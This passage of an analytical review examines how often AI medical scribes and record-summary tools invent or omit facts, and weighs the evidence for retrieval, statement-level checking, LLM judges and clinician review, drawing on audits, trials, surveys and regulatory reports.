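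The next largest group of errors was invented names and sexes. One note called a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. These errors resemble the ones in Kalai and Vempala's theorem more than most scribe errors do, because a name missing from the recording is an arbitrary fact that the model can fill in only by guessing. A scribe can also leave the name blank, but Fox and colleagues did not count how often scribes left names blank, so their audit can't show how often a scribe guesses when it should abstain.

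In a hospital, the patient's record would often supply the name, the sex and the date of the visit, so the researchers recalculated the rate without invented identities and dates, such as a specific day in August when the patient had said only "yesterday". The share of notes with a failure fell to 24.8%. A scribe with access to records could have a higher or lower rate, because the records might not prevent all the excluded errors and might prevent some of the remaining ones.

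### How far clinicians confirmed the findings

Fox, a physician, judged 21 of the verified findings and upheld 20. An independent clinician judged 12 others and upheld them all. Because these samples are very small, the 95% confidence intervals for the share upheld are wide: 77% to 99% for Fox and 76% to 100% for the independent clinician.

The clinicians also judged 13 candidate errors that the panel of models had rated as important but rejected. They did not know which items the panel had rejected. They considered all 13 genuine errors and graded 11 critical, meaning the error could plausibly affect the patient's treatment or safety. Between them, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

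Nearly all the candidates may have been real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error. The checks can't distinguish between these explanations. They also provide no evidence that the panel can separate real errors from false ones, because the clinicians accepted the candidates it had rejected as readily as those it had upheld. If the clinicians were right about the 13, the panel rejects some serious errors, and the true share of notes with a failure is probably above 31.3%.

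A larger panel of clinicians might not settle the matter. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which ten clinicians judged whether suspected documentation errors were real. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The effect of the review standard

To measure the effect of their own review standard, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 again review all 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, this time under a more lenient instruction.

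The original, strict instruction was to reject any candidate error the model was uncertain about, along with justified inferences, normal documentation habits and anything clinically immaterial. The lenient instruction was to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

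| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 as tie-breaker | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction made Claude Opus 5 accept 902 candidates it had rejected before, and it rejected none that it had accepted. When both models were given the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found a failure in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Using both models and a tie-breaker gave almost the same result as using Claude Opus 5 alone.

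The sampled notes had about 11 candidates each, and 9.3% of candidates were verified as errors. If verified errors were spread independently, about two thirds of the notes would have at least one. Only 27.8% did, because verified errors cluster in certain notes and several searches often find the same error.

The reviewers' instruction affects the verification rate much more for some kinds of error than for others. The strict panel verified 4.3% of the candidate errors about text in the wrong section, while the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. A wrong dose is easier to judge because the reviewer can compare two numbers. In the full audit, the panel verified 32.2% of the candidates about doses and measurements but 6.1% of those from the search for omissions, which require a judgment about what the note should contain.

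The panel also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note. When GPT-5.5, one of the panel's two reviewers, re-examined 40 rejected omissions, it gave this as the reason for rejecting ten. Suppose a note mentions a penicillin allergy in the patient's history but leaves it out of the allergy list. The panel would find no omission, although a doctor who checked only the list would miss the allergy.

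Even comparisons between products depend on the instruction. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates that the panel verified was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks.

There is no outside standard for deciding which instruction is right. The lenient rate is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how much editing the notes need, and the strict rate to one that wants to know how many notes contain an error that is hard to dispute.

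Companies that make these products have also found that error rates depend on how the notes are checked. The two rules in *Beyond Literal Summarization* gave rates of 35.2% and 9.1% for the same notes. In another 2026 preprint, Bergman and colleagues evaluated their own company's scribe. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. The software may have flagged trivial points, or the clinicians may have missed real errors. The second explanation is plausible, since the Stanford clinicians who reviewed hospital summaries confirmed many more omissions when a program suggested them. By quoting only the 6.2%, a company could report an error rate about a quarter as high for the same product.

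### Why the audits disagree about omissions

Other audits found a much larger proportion of omissions than Fox and colleagues did. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes with scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had doctors at a Californian health system rate 356 draft notes from their own visits.

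| Audit | How reviewers found errors | Main result | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Models compared notes with transcripts, and a strict panel reviewed the candidates | Failure in 31.3% of notes | 23.1% of findings |
| Biro and colleagues | Junior doctors checked notes of scripts they had read aloud | Error in 70% of notes | 83% and 54% of errors, by product |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders looked for key facts on a list | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong | 76.3% of errors |
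| Taylor and colleagues | Doctors relied on their memory of the visit | Concern about 32% of notes | 18% of notes |

Fox and colleagues also cite a study of notes by ChatGPT-4, which is not a commercial scribe, where omissions made up 86.3% of errors. They argue that differences in method alone could produce a spread as wide as the published 54% to 86%. Their own experiment only partly supports this. Across the four ways of reviewing the same candidates, omissions ranged from 22% to 34% of the verified errors, a spread of 12 percentage points compared with 32 in the published studies.

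Omissions were also only 31% of the sampled candidates before the panel reviewed them, so much of the gap between this audit and the others probably comes from how researchers searched for errors. Anderson and colleagues' graders had a list of facts that each note should contain, which makes missing facts easy to spot but is less suited to finding inventions that nobody thought to list. Fox and colleagues ran one search specifically for omissions and ten for other kinds of error. The products also differ. Biro and colleagues used the same procedure on two scribes and found omission shares 29 points apart, although each share is based on fewer than 70 errors.

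Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to Taylor and colleagues' 18%. But Taylor and colleagues asked doctors whether the draft left out anything they would have included, and the doctors could report only what they remembered, typically about four hours after the visit. The similarity also depends on the strict instruction. On the sampled notes, the panel verified about 0.3 omissions per note and the lenient reviewer about 2.5.

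Anderson and colleagues' results also show that most of the errors were avoidable. All five scribes missed or misreported the same 4.3% of the key facts, but at least one scribe got each of the others right. The free scribe got 46.1% of the facts wrong, while the four commercial ones averaged about 21%. The free scribe also made the most dangerous error. A clinician planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start antibiotics, but the scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would wait until tests confirmed an infection.

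### Comparisons with notes written by people

Fox and colleagues did not audit any notes by clinicians, so their 31.3% can't show whether scribes make documentation better or worse. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, using a scribe from Suki, a company where some of them worked. They used recordings of 97 real visits. Specialists who had not met the patients wrote a note from each recording, and two other clinicians rated that note and the scribe's without knowing which was which.

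The raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The 11-point difference is more informative than the 31%, because the same raters judged both kinds of note by the same standard. But the physicians could replay the recording, which a doctor in a busy clinic normally can't do, and only one physician wrote the notes for each specialty.

The hallucination rates come from a single yes-or-no item about whether any inaccuracies were due to invented content. Palm and colleagues report high agreement between their raters on this item. But Gupta's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* describes a later Suki test of the same rating scale on 84 pairs of notes, in which raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination.

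Studies that compare overall quality have reached opposite conclusions. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 people for five standard cases. The people's notes scored higher in every case, and the gap was widest for a patient with back pain, at 43.8 out of 50 against 20.3. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, the AI scribe's notes scored higher than the clinicians', at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, but this comparison was based on only 18 pairs.

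These quality scores are a poor substitute for an error count, because a well-organised note can score highly and still give the wrong dose. The outpatient scribe scored higher overall but slightly lower for accuracy. Palm and colleagues' raters found more hallucinations in the scribe's notes than in the physicians', yet preferred the scribe's notes more often, by 47% to 39%. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left something out, but every product's notes were rated "good" or "excellent".

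### What to ask about an error rate

A buyer should ask what the company counted, how its reviewers decided what was an error, and what exact instructions they followed. The same notes can look good or bad depending on the unit counted, as with the error rate of 1.47% of sentences in Asgari and colleagues' study. The result can also depend on how severe an error must be to count. Fox and colleagues describe a company that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but counted a missing item as a defect only if it was major or critical.

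The company should also say whether reviewers had the recording or transcript, whether the scribe had the patient's record, and which version of the product they tested. If it claims its scribe is as good as a doctor, the same reviewers should have judged doctors' notes of the same consultations by the same standard. Rates for particular errors, such as invented examinations or wrong doses, are more useful than a total that also includes misplaced text.

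The most relevant test uses the hospital's own consultations and applies one review standard to every product. Fox and colleagues' method cost about $530 in model fees for 565 notes, but a hospital would also need permission to send its transcripts to outside companies. A test of 115 notes is too small to separate two products whose true failure rates differ by ten points, because at that size the 95% confidence interval for the share of notes with a failure ran from 20.5% to 36.6%.

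## Trials of retrieval and automated checking

A hospital can reduce errors by giving the model a reliable text to work from, or by using software to compare the model's output with such a text. It also helps to warn the model that the prompt may contain mistakes, ask it to reason step by step, give it a better template for notes, or require it to abstain when its confidence is low. But none of these other changes gives the model new information.

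### How retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, or simply retrieval), a program looks up relevant text before the model answers. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) built a typical system around the 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer and describe it in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the guideline into overlapping passages of about 400 tokens. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

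2. When a question arrives, the program searches for passages with a similar meaning and, separately, for passages with the same words. It then merges the results.

3. A second model compares the 20 best candidates with the question and keeps five.

4. The program adds those five passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that can cite them.

The theory gives a good reason to expect retrieval to work. In the earlier example, a model recommended tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. If the prompt includes a guideline's passage on Lyme disease in pregnancy, the task becomes closed-domain. The theorem sets no minimum for errors on such a task, and a doctor or a program can check the answer against the passage. Retrieval should help most with arbitrary facts, such as the number of a recommendation in a guideline, and least with textbook facts that a good model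 already gets right.

Retrieval works only if the search finds the right passage, the passage is correct and the model follows it. Yona and colleagues add that a model with a search engine still has to determine when to search and how much weight to give results that conflict with what it learned in training.

### Trials with and without retrieval

Retrieval is the most studied safeguard in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026), a systematic review that included 18 studies of it. The most useful trials compare the same model with and without retrieval.

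Vollmer and colleagues put 50 questions about the cancer guideline to five models. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged any answer that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that invented details. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had a small open model review 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. Their program used each drug's code to find the package insert, so it didn't need to search. Senior pharmacists looked for statements that contradicted the insert or clinical guidance. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025) tested ChatGPT in informed-consent consultations, with and without a document of frequently asked questions.

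*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against retrieval. In the study, medical experts assessed answers to 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases.

| Trial | Errors counted | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | Answers with a hallucination, five models | 42% | 4% |
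| Liu and colleagues | Prescriptions with a hallucination in the review | 19.7% | 4.7% |
| *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* | Answers with a hallucination | 38% | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o | Answers not rated factual | 32% | 38% |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Answers not rated factual | 60.5% | 61.5% |

The most likely reason for the conflict is that one search found what the model needed far more often than the other. Vollmer and colleagues based their questions on the guideline that their system searched, and the top five passages included the right one 92% of the time. Kim and colleagues searched a large, mixed collection of medical texts. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 were. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the facts that experts considered essential to a good answer.

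The size of the improvement in the guideline trial is uncertain. Seventeen of the 50 questions asked about the grade or strength of a recommendation, which a model without the guideline can only reproduce from its training or guess, so 42% is probably higher than the error rate on ordinary questions. The grading also varied a lot. In an earlier round, human experts marked hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, but the automated judge later flagged 36%. The experts could tell which answers used retrieval 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed. The automated judge was given the same text, so it may have been able to distinguish them too. Still, hallucinations fell in all five models, and on 25 further questions they fell from 32% to 1%.

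The harm that Kim and colleagues found is also uncertain. GPT-4o's six-point decline is 12 answers out of 200, and some of that could be due to chance. They then had a model rewrite each query and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. The new system beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested on 2,374 exam questions. But for the two strongest models, it was no better than using no retrieval, as we would expect if strong models already know most of what the exams cover.

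Vollmer and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy, which experts and the judge scored from 1 to 5. Retrieval clearly improved the scores of the three weaker models, but the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were too small to rule out chance. GPT-5's hallucination rate still fell from 28% to 4%. A mostly correct answer can contain an invented detail, so retrieval can make a strong model safer without raising its accuracy score much.

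Results from other trials are just as mixed. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (2026) describes one in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations from advice about the contrast agents used in scans. In another, about antibiotics to prevent heart infections, retrieval lowered the accuracy of two of three models.

### How retrieval fails

The most common failure is retrieving the wrong passage. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested 25 models on 104 questions, and a radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for only 48 of them. With retrieval, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on those 48 questions and from 67% to 75% on all 104, which implies a gain of about four points on the other 56.

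Irrelevant passages can also make a model's answer worse. In Kim and colleagues' study, 94.0% of Llama's statements were factual when they cited a relevant passage, compared with 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. Retrieval also made Llama more likely to omit essential facts that the passages lacked. It included these facts 39.4% of the time, down from 46.7% without retrieval. The model seems to have relied on the passages and left out facts it could have supplied without them.

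Five hallucinations remained with retrieval in the informed-consent trial, four of them on questions that the source document didn't answer. For those four, the model should have told the patient that the document didn't cover the question.

Outdated text is harder to detect. Vollmer and colleagues used the March 2021 version of the guideline for both retrieval and the reference answers. If a recommendation had changed since then, a model that repeated the old one would still have scored as correct. Retrieval makes updates easier because a hospital can replace a document without retraining the model. In Liu and colleagues' system, updating a drug's information means editing a single record, but someone has to notice that the record is out of date.

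A model can also cite the wrong source. In Kim and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant to the question. Of all its references, 11.1% didn't match any retrieved passage, and the researchers could not confirm that all of those references existed.

Newer models with web search still make many citation errors, according to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). It describes a study of 8,050 references in 270 cardiology reviews. Problems appeared in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of these errors were completely invented references. In 77%, the reference gave a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article. PubMed numbers are arbitrary facts, so the models may have written them from memory instead of copying them from the search results.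 The study didn't compare these results with results from models without web search, so it can't show whether searching reduced the errors.

Errors in references are fairly easy to catch automatically. In a sample of 270 references, a checker based on a language model found 60 of the 62 with problems and raised about three false alarms. Checking whether the cited article supports the claim is harder.

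### Checking each statement

Statement-level verification checks each statement in a finished text against a trusted source. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built VeriFact, a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays.

1. A language model splits the summary into short statements, such as "the patient has a history of COPD". It splits the patient's earlier notes in the same way.

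2. For each statement, a search finds up to 50 relevant facts from the notes.

3. A language model labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, and explains why.

4. A clinician can then review the doubtful statements, or software can reject or revise the text.

One AI-written summary said that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the system labelled the statement "not supported".

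To test the system, three clinicians labelled each statement in summaries for 100 patients, and their majority label served as the standard. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final set of 13,070 statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. The system's highest agreement with the clinicians was 92.7% in the preprint and, according to Fox and colleagues, 93.2% in the later, published version.

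The preprint makes an unfair comparison when it suggests that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. It compares the system's agreement with the clinicians' majority vote to the agreement between two clinicians, which was at most 88.5%. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so a clinician will agree with the majority more often than with one colleague. The system's 92.7% agreement with the majority is for whole sentences, on which pairs of clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time. If no sentence split the clinicians three ways, they would have agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average, almost the same as the system. That figure slightly overstates the clinicians' performance, since their own votes count towards the majority.

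Agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors a checker catches, because most statements are true. When at least one of the three clinicians labelled a statement in an AI-written summary "not supported", their agreement was only 31–34%.

In an invented example, 15 of 1,000 statements are false, close to the rate Asgari and colleagues found in drafted notes. A checker catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

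| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 false statements | 12 | 3 |
| 985 true statements | about 49 | about 936 |

The checker classifies 948 of the 1,000 statements correctly. A program that approved every statement would classify 985 correctly but catch none of the 15 errors.

With this checker, a doctor would have to review 61 statements instead of 1,000. But about four out of five flags would be false alarms, and a doctor who got used to dismissing them might dismiss a real error too. If the software deleted every flagged statement instead, it would remove 12 falsehoods along with 49 true statements, some of which might be important. So flagging is usually safer than deleting unless false alarms are very rare.

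A third option is to correct the flagged statements. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested this on answers that GPT-4o had already written using retrieval. Their system splits an answer into facts, looks up new guideline passages for each one, rewrites any fact it classifies as false and checks it again, up to three times. It then rewrites the whole answer.

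On 40 real cases from a tumour board, where specialists meet to plan cancer treatment, the system found 46% of the false statements and flagged about 1% of the true ones as false. At those rates, it would catch about 7 of the 15 errors in the invented example and raise about 10 false alarms. The corrections improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. The system sometimes made a true statement false by flagging and rewriting it.

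Only one scientist, working under supervision, graded the tumour-board answers, which weakens that result. On a separate set of 60 questions graded by four blinded physicians, the corrections improved 10% of the answers and made none worse. Those questions were also less complex, so the change of graders may not explain the whole difference between the two results. The system was worse at finding hallucinations than at finding false statements in general. It found between 25% and 50% of the hallucinations in three sets of questions, but each set contained only about four to eight hallucinations.

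Any checker of this kind depends on the accuracy of its source. Chung and colleagues' system treats the record as true, so it will approve a mistake copied from an old note. It also can't find omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains.

### Finding what is missing

Many hospitals and companies use a simpler checker, a language model judge that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to their audit of scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges notice omissions. They made flawed copies of notes they had checked against the transcripts, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

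They then measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the original, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

The invented consultation about a cough shows why. The scribe's note reads "Three-week cough, no fever, on ramipril". A judge can check "no fever" against the transcript, but the note doesn't mention coughing up blood, so nothing prompts the judge to look for it. To find the omission, the judge has to identify everything important the patient said and check whether it is in the note.

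Models may also miss omissions for a technical reason. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which models easily found inserted text but often missed removed text. AbsenceBench suggests that this is because a model's attention mechanism can attend only to words that are present, not to gaps. Marking the gaps helped a great deal, but a hospital can't mark a gap it doesn't know about.

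Fox and colleagues tried telling the judge to look for omissions, asking for a score instead of a verdict, asking eight times, rewording the prompt, and having software optimise it. These changes mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes, regardless of whether anything was missing. Having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did help. This replaces one vague question about what is missing with many specific ones, such as whether the note mentions blood.

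| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a score, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Judge answers yes or no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The optimising software generated the single prompt in the last row, including the idea of listing facts, which nobody had specified. The prompt worked well only after the researchers allowed the model to reason at greater length.

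Even the best method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. If its rates held for 1,000 scribe notes, 154 of them with an omission (the audit's 15.4%), it would flag about 57 of those 154 and about 52 of the 846 without one. But the cutoffs did not carry over to real scribes' notes, so a hospital would have to set its own.

Both methods also failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. A longer list of facts isn't necessarily better. A crude version that listed about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note includes everything people said.

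The fact-listing methods resemble the way Fox and colleagues built their test, which may have helped the methods perform well. But the crude version used different prompts, and its underlying scores also separated the two kinds of note well, so the resemblance probably doesn't explain all of the benefit. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors missed omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness at catching omissions may be specific to language models.

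### How strong the evidence is for each safeguard

The evidence is strongest for retrieval from a source known to cover the question. Three trials with different tasks and reviewers found that it cut hallucinations by roughly three quarters or more. The evidence that searching a large, mixed collection helps is weaker, and some results are negative.

Statement-level checking has the next best support. Chung and colleagues tested it on thousands of statements, but only Vladika and colleagues measured whether it improved the final text. Their blinded test showed a modest benefit. Controlled comparisons also support the warning prompt and step-by-step reasoning, although neither method gives readers a source to check.

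Most of the evidence that listing facts helps find omissions comes from one research group at a company that sells evaluation tools. Most of it also relies on omissions that the group created itself.

Evidence for using several models as reviewers is weaker still. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had five models vote on whether statements in summaries of cancer research were faithful to the source. The panel agreed with experts better than the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.67 against 0.43), but pooling votes gives a panel an advantage over individuals. With more models voting, the panel accepted fewer statements that the experts considered hallucinations. The researchers did not test whether this led to better summaries. In the audit of scribes, adding a second model and a tie-breaker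 barely changed the result.

Results on the Med-HALT benchmark don't support training on medical text as a safeguard against hallucination, but some of the medical models tested were probably much smaller than the general ones. The evidence is better for rewarding factual accuracy during training, which roughly halved the rate of refuted claims from one medical model, Baichuan-M3.

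## Use in hospitals: observed errors, clinician review and rules

The usual safeguard for an AI draft is for a clinician to read, correct and approve it, which is simpler than retrieval or automated checking. Many hospitals now depend on this step. *Activated, Not Audited* (Idem Labs, 2026) reports that about half of US acute care hospitals outside the federal system used generative AI built into their electronic records by the end of 2025. Staff call up chart summaries made by Epic, which sells record systems, more than 16 million times a month. If one summary in 100,000 led to harm, there would be more than 160 cases a month.

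Idem Labs also reports that 70–80% of hospitals' AI tools arrive as features switched on by default, without the hospital formally choosing them. Idem Labs has a reason to stress how little hospitals check these tools, because its white paper argues for outside evaluation. But if the figure is roughly right, many hospitals first learn about a tool's errors by using it.

### A summary tool in seven hospitals

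Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' records, in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes their preprint. The researchers studied 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. They built a detector that splits each summary into the smallest factual statements and looks for hallucinations among them. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgments on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671.

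The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements. The summaries averaged about 60 statements, of which about seven were flagged. The share of summaries with at least one error must therefore be far above 12%, unless nearly all the errors fell in a few summaries. Readers could mistake the headline figure for that share.

The detector agreed with physicians on 286 of the 295 statements in the five test summaries. If it made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, the true hallucination rate could be from 8.7% to 14.8%, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or misses. Five summaries is a very small sample, though. High agreement is also easy to reach, since a detector that flagged nothing would agree with physicians on about 88% of statements if the 12% estimate is right.

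The rate is eight times the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found. Their figure is a share of sentences in notes from single consultations, however, so Epic's tool is not necessarily eight times worse.

The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, or about 12 for a patient with 200. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but it may partly be the tool's purpose. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes a feature called Inpatient Insights, probably the same tool, that analyses recent data and highlights important updates. A summary of the past day doesn't need a clinic letter from 2019 unless that letter contains the only record of a severe drug reaction. To find out how often summaries miss such facts, someone would have to count the important omissions, because the share of notes used doesn't measure them.

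The researchers also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries from the tool. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. The other 62.1% is not an error rate, because two accurate summaries can include different facts. But two doctors who open the same patient's summary may get different impressions of the patient.

### A discharge summary pilot

At Stanford, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries as part of ordinary work on a hospital ward. Physicians reported hallucinations in 2% of the summaries and omissions in 25%. The pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the AI's text in 57% of them, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. They gave feedback on about a quarter of the summaries, so the error rates could be too high if they mostly commented on bad ones, or too low if they were too busy to comment when a summary needed a lot of work.

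Many of the omissions had more to do with how the software was set up than with the language model. The software wrote its drafts overnight, so they lacked anything that happened the next day. It also used only physicians' notes, so the drafts missed some laboratory and pathology results. A hospital could fix both problems by running the software later and giving it more of the record. Other omissions, which are harder to fix, were details that the model had failed to identify as important.

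Physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1.33 is the usual cutoff for significant burnout. Median savings in documentation time, however, were at most 2.9 minutes per physician and were not statistically significant. One physician told Stanford University (2026) that she had noticed a patient's anaemia because of a summary. The anaemia was not central to the hospital stay but mattered to the patient's primary care team. A draft can therefore prevent a doctor from omitting something. Stanford kept the tool in use for six months after the pilot and switched it off only because its record supplier was about to introduce a similar one.

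### Reports from patients

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) presents the English patient watchdog's findings on scribes. The watchdog published it on 16 July, and the individual cases reached the national press at the end of August. They come from patients who described their experiences in their own words. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, recounts several:

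- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was left believing they had it.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

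The Prozac note is a closed-domain hallucination, and the migraine summary is an omission. Any checker that looked only for the word "demyelination" would miss the dropped "null". A similar keyword check would have missed the cancelled splint in the audit by Fox and colleagues.

These cases show that serious errors get past clinicians, but not how often. Healthwatch England received 44 stories through a survey that anyone could answer, and it began the research because patients had already complained about errors. Patients with accurate notes have much less reason to respond, although one reported that a clinic letter was more accurate than usual. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do.

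The watchdog also commissioned a representative poll of 4,039 adults, which measured opinion and awareness but not errors. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Presumably some of their clinicians had not used one, but others may have used one without mentioning it, and patients who don't know about a scribe can't report its mistakes.

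In the poll, 48% of people said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% would be if they were discussing domestic abuse. If a patient keeps quiet because the scribe is recording, the note may lack the most important fact even if it matches the transcript perfectly, and neither a reviewer nor an automated checker could find that omission.

More than 40% of Australian doctors now use AI scribes, according to *Off the Record*, a report by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch. Cullen (2026) discusses the report in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* and is mainly concerned with what companies do with the recordings. The 40% figure shows how quickly doctors have adopted scribes, but not how accurate the notes are.

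### Reports from clinicians

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* includes a survey of 70 clinicians. In it, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought that one could harm a patient. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 70. For instance, 64 people would be 91.4% and 65 would be 92.9%. Perhaps some clinicians skipped questions. The first figure would fit 56 out of 61, for example, and the second would fit 50 out of 59.

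The survey probably overstates how common the experience is, because clinicians who have seen a hallucination have more reason to respond. Even a representative survey would be a poor measure of error rates, because nearly everyone who uses a fallible tool for long enough will see it fail. If 5% of answers contain a hallucination that the reader can spot, about 92% of clinicians will have seen one after 50 answers. If the rate is 1%, the same share will have seen one after about 250 answers.

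*Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British GPs, including how often the 141 who used an AI scribe saw errors. Among those users, 45 (32%) saw errors often or always, and 20 of them (14% of users) described errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 55% of users thought the scribe's notes were better than standard ones, and 80% spent less time on documentation.

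The 141 GPs surveyed had chosen to use a scribe and kept using it, so the sample would exclude doctors who stopped because of errors. The GPs could also report only the errors they had noticed. Nearly nine in ten used Heidi Health, so the survey is a poor guide to other scribes.

### Official reports of errors

Regulators hear about very few of these errors. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a reporting system called Yellow Card. It received only five reports about scribes in the year to the beginning of May 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers. In the GP survey, 20 people had seen errors they considered significant or worse, so the true number of errors across the country must be far higher than five.

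Part of the problem was the website. HSJ searched it for 23 registered scribe suppliers and found only three. The MHRA added the rest after HSJ asked about them, and pointed out that people could have used a separate form. Experts told HSJ that many clinicians don't know about the system or are too busy to use it.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals. According to its notice, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, adoption of scribes is outpacing evidence about their effects on safety, and the ways of reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks. Investigators will look at how scribes have contributed or might contribute to patient harm, and expect to report in summer 2027. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*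 (Yesil, 2026) describes a review that criticises health systems for measuring whether doctors like the software but neglecting whether patients are safe.

There is little evidence of actual harm. One patient, who worked in healthcare and spotted the mistake, told Healthwatch that getting a wrong diagnosis from an AI summary and then hearing it called a typo was very traumatising. Stanciuc recounts cases of wrong records and wrong information, but these don't show whether anyone was physically injured. Because so little is reported, the small number of known cases is weak evidence that scribes are safe.

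### Whether clinicians catch the errors

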